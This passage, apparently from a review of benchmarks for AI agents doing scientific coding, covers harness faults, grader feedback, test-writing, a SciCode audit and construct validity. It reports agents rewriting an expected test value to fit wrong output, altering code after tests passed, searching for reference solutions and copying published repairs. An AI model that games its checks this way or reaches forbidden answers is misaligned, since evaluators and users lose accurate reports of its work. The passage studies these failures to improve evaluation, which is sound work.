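A badly connected harness can also give a good model a very low score. *PDEAgent-Bench* tested GPT-5.4 directly and inside three agent systems, without letting any of them see the results of running a solver. On DOLFINx problems, GPT-5.4 alone solved 46.0%. It solved 44.7% inside CodePDE, 43.6% inside OpenHands and 3.7% inside Mini-SWE, where almost every failure was a program that didn't run or gave invalid output. A fault in how the harness passed on the task or collected the answer seems more likely than the paper's explanation, that Mini-SWE struggles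 to write runnable code, because the same model scored 46.0% alone. Liu and Han mention a study in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after it was properly connected to the benchmark.

### Feedback from the grader

Running its own tests shows an agent only the errors those tests can detect. *PDEAgent-Bench* also gave GPT-5.4 feedback from the hidden grader, with up to three attempts per problem. After a failure, the model received the original task again, the beginning of its previous program and a report on what went wrong.

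The report depended on the stage at which the program failed. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and a list of common mistakes. If the answer was inaccurate, the report could include the size of the error and advice such as checking the signs and boundary conditions. If the program was too slow, the report could include the running time. The model never received the reference solution or the limits its program had to meet.

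| Library | One attempt | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| Firedrake | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| deal.II | 19.2% | 26.8% |

More programs ran after feedback, so much of the gain came from repairing crashes, invalid output and misused library functions. Slow viscous flows remained difficult, as did problems in which a current carries a substance faster than the substance diffuses. The model has to choose a different numerical method for these problems, and it can rarely tell which one from an error message.

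The improvement overstates what a scientist could expect from feedback, for two reasons. First, a problem counts as solved if any of the three attempts passes, so the natural comparison is with three attempts without feedback, but the developers don't report that result. Second, a scientist with a new problem can give the model crash messages and running times, but can't tell it that its answer is 2% off without already having the solution.

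### Writing tests as a separate skill

Without a grader, an agent depends on its own tests. Hamdi and colleagues measured test-writing separately by giving all 15 models a description of what a test should check and asking for the test in a single pass. A test succeeds only if it is loose enough to accept the reference solution and strict enough to reject every faulty program the researchers prepared for it.

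GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests succeeding on average, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 76.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna with 74.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing the programs, reached only 49.9%, while Luna wrote correct programs in 54.1% of attempts. A model's performance on one task is therefore a weak predictor of its performance on the other.

The results for individual tasks show the same split, with some programs hard to write but easy to test and others the reverse. Models almost never wrote the plate element's shape functions correctly, yet seven models wrote successful tests for those functions every time. Nearly every attempt at the full plate analysis succeeded with all the helper functions supplied, but nine models never wrote a successful test for it.

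These percentages depend heavily on which tests the researchers asked for. Fable 5.1 scored 0% on one version of the three-dimensional vibration task and 100% on another, although both versions require the same function. The scores also measure success at catching prepared faults, which may be easier or harder than catching a model's own mistakes.

### How wrong code passed the agents' own checks

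In 249 agent runs, 146 with SimpleAgent and 103 with OpenHands, the agent checked its work in some way but still submitted code that failed the benchmark's tests. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the faults in that checking into six categories, and a run can belong to several.

| Fault in the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibrating solid only on a cube aligned with the axes. Its code failed on a distorted mesh. |
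| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct behaviour under rigid motion as confirmation of its method. Its code also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Code and test share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. |
| Agent changes the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
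| Agent changes the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests passed. The new version produced a negative total for plastic strain, which can only accumulate. |
| Tolerance is too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

About 88% of the runs had tests that covered too few cases, checks that were too general, or both. General checks are tempting because they can be written without knowing the correct answer. For example, a test can check that a stiffness matrix is symmetric, as it should be in these problems, but many incorrect matrices would also pass.

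An error shared by a program and its tests is harder to remove by adding tests. Suppose an agent reads the rod's diffusion constant as 0.01 instead of 0.1. Its program gives 0.906 at the mid-point, and it gets the same expected value by putting the wrong constant into the exact formula, so the test passes. More tests from the same agent would repeat the mistake. This kind of error appeared in 7 of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong submissions (37%) and 11 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 68 (16%). Stronger models may submit fewer wrong programs without becoming better at noticing their own misreadings, although 19 cases are too few to be sure.

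Changes after testing are partly due to the harness. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which required the latest run to finish without an error but didn't check that the submitted code was the code in that run. A harness could prevent these cases by submitting the exact file that passed the tests.

Hamdi and colleagues classified the checking only in failed runs, so the percentages don't describe successful ones. If agents that submitted correct code also tested only a simple cube, poor coverage can't by itself explain why others failed. The largest category is also partly circular, because when code passes the agent's tests but fails the benchmark's, the agent's tests have by definition missed something.

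### Who assigned the categories

Hamdi and colleagues developed the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs and testing draft definitions on language models. Three LLM judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, then classified all 249 runs independently. Each judge received the task, a record of everything the agent did, the submitted code, the reference solution and the benchmark's result for each test input. The judges had to cite evidence for each category and ignore faults that the agent had corrected before submitting.

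All three judges chose exactly the same categories in 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra adjudicated the other 145. It received the evidence and the three judgements without the judges' names, and was instructed to reassess each case rather than simply follow the majority. It could also add categories that no judge had chosen.

Agreement before adjudication was moderate to good. Fleiss's kappa, which extends the chance-corrected measure described earlier to more than two judges, was 0.61 for poor coverage, 0.67 for general checks, 0.73 for shared errors and 0.88 for untested changes. For poor coverage, a pair of judges agreed in about 83% of cases, compared with 57% expected by chance.

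One model therefore decided 58% of the cases, and it tended to find more faults. All six categories are more common in the final results than in the judges' own classifications. Poor coverage, for example, rose from 68.1% to 73.1%. Hamdi and colleagues don't report comparing the final categories with an expert's, so the ranking of faults by frequency is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### A separate coder and tester

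The shared errors were a reason to give the testing to a different agent. In an exploratory experiment, Hamdi and colleagues paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, one as coder and the other as tester, and then swapped the roles. Both agents read the task, but neither saw the other's conversation.

The coder could run its program up to three times before handing a version to the tester. The tester received each version in compiled form, so it could run the program but not read the source. It wrote tests from the task description, kept them for later versions and sent the coder written comments with the names of the failed tests. The tester, not the coder, submitted the program, and could do so only when all its tests passed.

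One run on a rubber-like solid, with Fable 5.1 as coder and Astra as tester, went as follows:

1. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹. An agent working alone might well have submitted it.
2. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Its comments led Fable to correct the tangent, the derivative that the solver uses to improve each guess. Four tests still failed.
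3. Astra moved the whole boundary by the same amount. This shouldn't strain the material, so the interior point should have moved equally far, but it didn't.
4. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative of a shape function and corrected it. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had by then written, and also passed the benchmark.

The table compares the pairs with the same models working alone in a single pass.

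| Setting | Correct out of 85 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable alone | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

Astra with Fable as tester had the highest pass@3 and pass^3 in the study. With the roles swapped, the pair produced only one more correct program than Fable alone, but succeeded more consistently.

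The experiment can't establish that having a separate tester caused the gain. Neither Fable nor Astra worked alone in SimpleAgent, so the only baseline for them is a single pass in which they couldn't run code. The gain could come from running code, from extra computation, from combining two different models, or from keeping every test and rerunning it. Hamdi and colleagues also designed the pair after studying failures on these same 17 tasks. They call for a comparison between separate agents and a single agent with the same computing budget. A test in which Astra plays both roles would separate the effect of a fresh conversation from that of a second model.

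All 170 runs ended with the tester's approval, but 16 of the approved programs were wrong. Fifteen of these were for the plate's shape functions or for the plate analysis without helper functions. On the plate analysis, the pair succeeded three times with Astra as coder and never with Fable as coder, the same as each model had done alone. In the test-writing track, both models had written perfect tests for the shape functions, but as testers they approved wrong shape functions in eight of ten runs. Evidently, the models could reject a few prepared faults in the shape functions but often missed the faults in each other's code.

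### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent with internet access may find the answer instead of working it out. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, calls this solution contamination. Unlike contamination of the training data, it can affect a model that is older than the benchmark.

In the finite element study, some OpenHands agents downloaded material from the public FEM-Bench repository, which contained tasks from the benchmark's first version. The 17 test tasks were different, but code for one finite element problem can help with another. Hamdi and colleagues had already blocked the agents' access to the reference solutions on the researchers' computers, after agents searched for them in early runs. They don't report how many runs used the repository or whether it helped. OpenHands still had a lower overall success rate than SimpleAgent, which was offline, but individual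 OpenHands successes are harder to trust.

On general software benchmarks, the effect can be large. Liu and Han discarded early runs in which 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had retrieved the published repair. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. It could evidently have solved about two-thirds of them without copying, but nobody could have known that from the original score.

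CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) and the methods in these studies point to the following precautions for a fair test:

- **Restrict the network.** The agent should be able to reach the model that drives it and nothing else. A list of blocked sites is weaker, because the same material may be available elsewhere.
- **Clear the workspace.** The evaluator should remove reference solutions, later versions of the code and any history that contains them.
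- **Supply what the agent legitimately needs.** Packages and documentation should be available offline. Liu and Han had to install one search tool in advance because its harness normally downloads it at first use.
- **Grade elsewhere.** The grader should run the submitted code in a fresh environment, on inputs that the agent hasn't seen, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.
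- **State the rules and check the records.** The prompt should specify which sources and tools the agent may use. Evaluators should publish these rules and review what the agents actually did, with language models to help search long records and people to confirm what they find.

CAISI now runs its own coding evaluations fully offline.

Testing agents offline is less realistic, because scientists look things up and their agents will too. When nobody has answered a research question, searching the literature is part of the job and can't reveal an existing solution. An evaluator who wants to measure how well agents search can allow internet access, but then has to set problems whose solutions are not online.

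## Auditing a benchmark for faulty problems and tests

A problem may be faulty if every strong model fails it. Scores on SciCode raised this suspicion in mid-2026. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for 21 July, Claude Fable 5 passed 60% of subproblems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 passed 59%, and Muse Spark 1.1 passed 58%. The next nine models scored between 53% and 56%. Among them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

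Faulty tests can produce this kind of plateau. Suppose that a share p of a model's programs is correct, and that the tests reject a share r of the correct programs and accept a share a of the wrong ones. The model's score is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

With r = 0.4 and a = 0, a perfect model scores 60%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 57%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 51%. The tests lower all three scores and shrink the gap between the last two models from 10 percentage points to 6.

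### What the audit found

Hu and colleagues audited all 65 SciCode test problems. For each problem, one specialist ran the reference solution against its own tests, recalculated the expected answers and looked for gaps in the wording. A second specialist then had to reproduce every fault and try to refute the repair. In problem 13, a solver for Maxwell's equations, fixing one wrong symmetry led them to redesign the tests for six later steps.

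The auditors counted 263 defects. One was that problem 2, on focusing a laser beam, has no unique answer, so they removed the problem. Of the other 262, they judged that 192 could make a correct program fail and eight could let a wrong one pass. The remaining 62 were neutral, such as spelling mistakes.

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | The prompt leaves a sign open, but the test accepts only one |
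| Wrong formula, sign or label | 33 | A minus sign should be a plus |
| Dependence on one random sequence or scheme | 22 | The test requires the exact output of a seeded run |
| Test that exercises too little or the wrong thing | 14 | The input is too symmetrical |
| Excessive tolerance requirement | 13 | The test compares rounding errors |
| Contradiction between text and reference | 9 | The text excludes a boundary that the reference includes |
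| Answer that correct methods can't reproduce | 9 | The stored result comes from an unconverged run |
| Clerical fault | 85 | A physical constant has lost its leading digits |

The 192 score-lowering defects affect 155 of the 287 scored subproblems. Hu and colleagues classed 150 of the defects (78%) as requiring specialist knowledge to detect. That share is probably a little high, because it includes cases where the prompt doesn't say whether to number the parts of a quantum system from zero or one, an omission any careful programmer could notice.

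The 192 are also potential rather than observed causes of failure. Several prompts, for instance, were missing the "1.6" from the electron's charge, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Any strong model can supply the value, but it may use 1.602 instead of 1.6. If the answer is proportional to the charge, that changes it by 0.125%, which is 125 times NumPy's default relative tolerance.

### Seven faults in detail

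Problem 74 asks for a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. The signs aren't unique, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3). The final entry of R is −1.498 if a program takes one optional last step and +1.498 if it doesn't. The last column of Q changes sign too, so the product is the same. The test accepted only the negative value, but the prompt didn't mention the last step.

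Problem 22 describes how the mathematical expansion of a light beam changes when the coordinates rotate. A rotation can't make the beam stronger or weaker, so the matrix that represents it must preserve lengths. The formula in the scientific background had −2 where it should have had +2, so the resulting matrix didn't preserve lengths. The stored answers came from the same formula, so a model that copied it could pass, while one that used the correct formula would fail.

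The helium simulation in problem 68 uses a population of "walkers", each a possible arrangement of the two electrons. The program periodically copies walkers with high weights and deletes those with low weights. Two walkers with weights of 1 and 3 should leave 0.5 and 1.5 copies on average. The original test required the exact survivors from one seeded call to a NumPy function, so it rejected other valid ways of choosing them. The new test makes 20,000 draws and checks the frequencies. It accepts any unbiased method and rejects one that ignores the weights or squares them.

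Subproblem 5.1 had the opposite weakness, because a flawed program could pass its original test. The problem asks for six perpendicular vectors, built by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by a matrix. The original starting vector had seven entries that read the same in both directions, and the matrix preserved this symmetry. A symmetrical list of seven numbers has only four free entries, so at most four such vectors can be independent, and the calculation broke down before it reached the sixth. Using an asymmetrical starting vector fixed the test.

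In problem 30, the program compares an exact second derivative with a numerical one,

(f(x + δ) − 2f(x) + f(x − δ))/δ².

Dividing by δ² magnifies rounding errors. If δ were 10⁻⁵, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would become 10⁻⁶. The test compared the size of a submitted solution's discrepancy with that of the reference solution's, which was mostly rounding error. An independent program with equally good physics would round differently and fail.

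Problem 8 involves filtering an image by frequency. The prompt says the filter should not include the cut-off frequency, but the reference solution included it. This changed about 0.45% of the pixels, enough to fail a program that followed the instructions.

Some tests even rejected an answer more accurate than the reference. Problem 57 asks for the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, the lowest of which is exactly 1 in the units used. The reference solution returns the first value past this level on a coarse grid, 1.0289, so a program that refined the estimate would fail. Hu and colleagues class the fault as an unstated convention. Stating the convention makes the test fair, but comparing the answer with the exact value would be scientifically better.

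### How one fault fails a whole problem

The Haldane problem described earlier had four defects. The model has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the prompt for the second function didn't specify which band to use. A program that used the upper band would return −1 where the expected value was +1, and its map in the third step would also have the wrong signs. A program that used the lower band could still fail the third step, because the test required exact agreement over the whole map, and correct programs can differ near the boundaries on a coarse grid. In either case the main problem counts as unsolved, even if all three functions are sound.

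These faults were so widespread that they could account for nearly all of the low scores. A model that wrote perfect code but failed every subproblem with a score-lowering defect would pass 132 of the 287 subproblems, or 46%. It would solve only the six main problems out of 64 that have no such defect, or 9%. The real models that Hu and colleagues tested passed 45% to 60% of the original subproblems and solved 9% to 27% of the main problems.

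### Scores before and after correction

Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on both versions with the same harness. The models received the scientific background and had one attempt at each step.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
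| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
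| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth on main problems after the corrections. Its original lead meant little, because it had solved 17 problems and the sixth-placed model had solved 14. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight more than Seed, and GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. Most scores come from single runs, so the smaller gaps in the new ranking could still be due to chance.

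Kimi K3 passed six more subproblems than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original version and 26 fewer on the corrected one. Its default choices may have matched the unstated conventions more often, or the original solutions may have been in its training data. Some of the difference could also be luck. An evaluator could investigate by checking whether Kimi K3 reproduced the original answer on steps where that answer was plainly wrong.

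### Did the corrections make the problems easier?

The corrections changed the prompts as well as the tests, so the models had more information the second time. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues regraded the programs that models had written for the original prompts, using the corrected tests. The table gives the number of subproblems passed out of 287, then the number of main problems solved out of 64.

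| Model | Old programs, old tests | Old programs, new tests | New programs, new prompts and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 / 13 | 200 / 25 | 273 / 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 / 11 | 196 / 24 | 279 / 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 / 16 | 175 / 20 | 265 / 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 / 10 | 168 / 19 | 242 / 45 |

Better grading alone produced 20% to 35% of the gain on subproblems, and it sometimes had a large effect on main problems. For example, regrading DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview's old programs added 30 subproblems to its passes and raised its total of main problems from six to 19.

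Regrading underestimates how many of the old programs were sound. The corrected test for problem 74 still accepts only one sign, so a program that used the other sign fails again. In 16 subproblems, the auditors had also changed the function's inputs or outputs, which can make scientifically correct old code fail. The rest of the gain came when the models wrote new programs from the fuller prompts. Some of it came from removing unfair guesswork, though the prompts may also have given the models extra help.

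Hu and colleagues reply that they added necessary conventions and repaired the grading "without reducing the scientific difficulty of the problems". This is convincing when the missing detail was a sign or the base of a logarithm, since scientific knowledge would not reveal which one the test expects. It is less convincing when a prompt lacked a formula. Problem 55, on the formation of striped patterns, originally described its numerical method only in general terms, and the audit log lists two explicit update formulas among the missing details. Problem 60 lacked formulas that correct for distant particles in a simulated fluid. A specialist could derive these or look them up, so a model that receives them has less to work out.

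Auditors can avoid this by changing the test. In problem 31, the model has to separate mixed signals, and the order, sign and scale of the recovered signals are arbitrary. The auditors wrote a test that accepts any order and sign, as long as each recovered signal correlates almost perfectly with a true one, so they didn't have to tell the model which order to use.

The authors' reply could be tested directly by having models write several new programs from both the old and the new prompts, then grading the programs with tests that accept every valid convention. Hu and colleagues did not run such a comparison, which would have required more paid model calls. The regrading is good evidence that SciCode understated what models could do, but it's much less certain that a score of 95% on the corrected version measures the ability the original was meant to test.

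### Who has checked the corrections

Every reviewer was also an author of the audit, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not replace outside, blind validation. The second reviewer saw each proposed fault before judging it, so the audit does not measure how often two experts would independently find the same faults. As of early December 2026, SciCode's makers do not appear to have published a reply, and no outside group appears to have re-run the comparison.

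But many of the corrections are easy to check without trusting the authors. The background to problem 54 lists the points for a standard method of numerical integration as 0 and ±3/5, and the correction changes ±3/5 to ±√(3/5). The method weights the middle point by 8/9 and the outer two by 5/9, and should give the exact integral of x² from −1 to 1, which is 2/3. The original points give 2 × 5/9 × 9/25 = 0.4, while the corrected ones give 2 × 5/9 × 3/5 = 2/3.

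Some outside evidence also supports these findings. Users had already reported on SciCode's public issue tracker that some tolerances were too strict and that some reference solutions failed their own tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also found contradictions in SciCode's instructions when it examined a small sample of objections to supposedly correct programs. Tian and colleagues had put every problem through three rounds of checks, so even a careful process can miss faults like these.

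The corrections may also have introduced weaknesses. The new helium test is loose enough to accept a cruder approximation whose energy is off by 0.042 hartree. When Hu and colleagues ran the test with different random seeds, the deviation plus three standard errors was at most 0.022 hartree. A tolerance of 0.03 hartree would have accepted their runs and rejected the cruder approximation.

Such details matter more now that the best models score close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol failed five subproblems, each in a different main problem. If remaining faults in the tests caused two of those failures, its true score on main problems would be 95.3%, not 92.2%.

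The original benchmark remained in use for a while after the audit. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 62.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, narrowly the highest it had recorded. Its index has since moved to other science benchmarks, including harder physics problems and scientific tasks for agents. Princeton HAL's *SciCode Leaderboard* has paused adding new models.

### When tests accept wrong code

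SciCode had lenient tests as well as strict ones. The test for problem 66 should have accepted only energies within 2 units of the reference, but a misplaced bracket removed the lower limit, so an energy of minus a million would have passed. The test for problem 52 required only one of the values to match, and the angular momentum was enough, so a program could report an energy of 42 for the lowest state of hydrogen and pass.

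The official count of eight lenient tests is probably too low. In one step of problem 21, on how a semiconductor absorbs light, two expected answers were zero and the third was about 10⁻²⁷. NumPy's absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁸, so a program that always returned zero passed every test. The log entry for this fault is clear, but it appears among the tests that were too strict.

Lenient tests are also harder to find than strict ones, because few people question a pass, whereas someone may investigate the failures that a strict test causes. Running the reference solution doesn't help, since it passes both kinds of test. The auditor has to write incorrect programs and check whether they pass.

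General software benchmarks have had this problem for years. Researchers at Stanford cite HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks that needed a stricter successor because its tests kept missing important bugs. In SWE-bench, models repair real software, and their repairs are graded with tests from that software's own project. Hu and colleagues cite UTBoost, a 2025 study in which Yu and colleagues strengthened SWE-bench tests that had let faulty repairs through.

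A newer version, SWE-Bench Pro, has some tests that are too strict and others that check too little. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in their software environments, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny.

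The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorised solutions, since a model that reproduces the original repair from memory can pass even an unreasonable test. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

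A faulty benchmark can thus produce either a plateau at 60% or a rapid rise to 80%. A benchmark can still be faulty after a round of checking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed", although people had specifically validated its 500 tasks.

### An audit procedure

Suppose a benchmark asks for the temperature at the middle of the heated rod at t = 1. The stored answer, 0.3739, came from a program that used Δx = 0.1, and the test uses NumPy's default tolerance. An auditor could proceed as follows.

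1. Choose problems that every strong model fails, along with a random sample of those that every model passes. Shared failures lead to strict tests, and the sample gives some chance of finding lenient ones. A language model can help with this first search, but a specialist should check what it finds and some of what it doesn't flag.

2. Run the reference solution with old and new library versions and, if it uses random numbers, with several seeds. The rod program passes its own test every time, so this step reveals nothing wrong.

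3. Ask an outside expert to solve the problem from the prompt alone and list every choice it leaves open. For the rod, these are the grid, the time step and the required accuracy. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes two rounds of such attempts on 159 biology tasks, after which 115 remained in the verified set.

4. Recalculate the stored answer by another route, such as an exact formula, a finer grid or a known symmetry. The exact temperature is 0.3727. The stored answer is 0.33% too high, and the test rejects programs that are more accurate than the reference.

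5. Repair the fault with as little help to the model as possible. State a convention if it is arbitrary, widen the test if several answers are valid, and remove the problem if nothing determines the answer. Here the auditor can store the exact value, allow an error of 0.5%, and state that accuracy in the prompt. Without that statement, a correct program with the largest stable time step would fail, because its answer is 1.7% too low.

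6. Try the new test on programs known to be right and wrong. Programs with Δx = 0.1 and Δx = 0.05 now pass with small time steps. The insulated rod fails, and so does the program with D mistyped as 0.101. But a program that only prints 0.373 passes. A second input catches it, since D = 0.2 should give 0.139.

7. Have a second expert reproduce the fault and try to break the repair. For a sample of problems, both experts should also look for faults independently before comparing notes. Their rate of agreement gives some idea of how many faults a single reviewer misses.

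8. Grade the models' saved programs with the new tests, then collect several new programs from both the old and the new prompts. This separates the effect of better grading from that of fuller instructions. Publish the results for each problem, a log of every change and a version number. Hu and colleagues also publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the files, so that other evaluators can confirm they are using the same version.

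## Judging how far the results carry to research work

A benchmark score describes how a model did on one set of problems under one set of conditions. Deciding whether to trust the model with research based on that score requires a broader inference. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a questionnaire to measure a personality trait, and they call the strength of the inference construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it for language models as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

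Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers read 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale). Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of an ability separately when it has several, and doing scientific coding without supervision has at least five parts.

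### Five claims that a score may support

| Claim about the model | A test that bears on it | What the benchmarks mostly omit |
|---|---|---|
| It can implement a specified calculation | Supply the equations and the method, then run the code on hidden inputs | Large existing programs and long simulations |
| It does so reliably | Make many attempts at varied problems and count how often all succeed | Enough attempts to reveal rare failures |
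| It can choose the equations and method | Supply only the scientific question and let experts judge the assumptions | The choice itself, because the prompt usually makes it |
| It can recognise a wrong result | Mix correct and faulty programs, with no reference answer available | The model's own mistakes on problems nobody has solved |
| It can carry a project through | Supply a goal, data and ample time, then examine the result and the records | Dead ends, changes of plan and deciding when the work is finished |

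The benchmarks in the earlier sections give good evidence about specified calculations and much less about the rest of research work. Even a perfect record gives little information about rare failures. If a model succeeded in all 85 of 85 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a failure to rule out a rate above 1% at the same level.

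A test of one of these abilities may not be a good measure of another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check this. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). In the finite-element study, the model that was best at writing programs was mediocre at writing tests for them, so a coding score is a poor measure of checking ability.

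### Repairing research software

*AInsteinBench* covers work inside large software packages that scientists already use, which most of the other benchmarks omit. The best model tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, resolved 44.0% of the tasks, but the rate varied greatly between packages.

| Software | Field | Tasks resolved by Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Qiskit | Quantum computing | 67.6% |
| OpenMM | Molecular dynamics | 53.7% |
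| Einstein Toolkit and AMReX | Relativity and fluid flow | 44.1% |
| PySCF | Quantum chemistry | 38.3% |
| RDKit | Chemical structures | 19.6% |

Many RDKit tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, which the models handled badly. Claude resolved 59.3% of the easy tasks but only 30.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.2 points behind Claude overall but solved 17.0% of the hard tasks. That gap would matter to a group with hard problems, and the overall scores don't show it.

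The strongest models usually found the right files, but they failed more often on the science. In one Einstein Toolkit task, the generated code mishandled a mathematical limit and left out an absolute value, and changing two lines made the simulation accurate. Some of the models' repairs looked sensible locally but broke a conservation law, for example by changing the total number of electrons.

Most tasks come from changes that the software's maintainers had accepted, so somebody had already noticed the fault and decided what would count as fixing it. The benchmark's reviewers discarded reports that were too vague and, where a task required a new function, added its name and inputs to the description. These choices are sensible for a fair test, but they mean that agents don't have to discover that a program is wrong. The selection also favours packages with good tests and documentation,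 so the 44% probably overstates how well the same agents would do on a laboratory's untidy private code. The models date from late 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher.

### Repeating published astrophysics

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the main results of 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers. Researchers who wrote the papers helped divide them into 111 tasks, each with a numerical answer and a tolerance. The agents received the data and the papers' text with the answers removed. They had up to six hours and five million tokens for each attempt at a paper.

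The tasks range from clerical to very demanding. In an easy one, the agent must count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In a harder one, it must find the three most common masses in a population of black holes, with uncertainties. In one of the hardest, it must write the core of Abacus, a program that calculates gravity between enormous numbers of particles, and show that its typical force error is about 0.001%.

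The best of seven models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 22% (under 20% in the paper's abstract). Each model made three attempts at every paper, and its best attempts were much better than its average. So the agents could do many of the tasks, but not reliably, which is the difference between the first two claims in the table.

Ye and colleagues believe that an agent's ability to replicate existing research probably predicts how reliable it would be in new research. Bean and colleagues would call this a claim of predictive validity, and it needs its own evidence. The Abacus task gives the agent a method in numbered steps, but in a new project the agent would have to choose one. To test the belief, researchers would need to give the same agents new questions in the same fields and check whether those that replicate well also do well on the new questions.

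A model may still reproduce an answer that was removed from the manuscript, because the papers are public and it may have been trained on the originals. A correct number is better evidence of ability when the agent's code produces it. Ye and colleagues had experts read some of the agents' records, partly to look for guessing and workarounds.

### Writing follow-up papers on open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, set problems with no known solution. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. In another, it must find where a theory of laser-driven plasma waves stops matching particle simulations. About half the problems have no single number to improve,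 so the agent has to decide what experiment would answer the question.

The scientists also specified what a successful paper must contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. Nine agents then attempted all 15 problems. They had the original papers, code and data, internet access and no time limit, as well as eight powerful GPUs for six of the problems.

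Nobody guided the agents while they worked. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it and asked it to review its own submission, for up to five rounds. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours each. A submission had to pass three gates:

1. **Integrity:** the paper reports what the agent actually did, and its numbers match the records.
2. **Completeness:** every required file and record is present.
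3. **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

None passed all three. The last column of this table gives the average share of individual completeness and success conditions that each agent met.

| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Passed completeness | Passed sufficiency | Conditions met |
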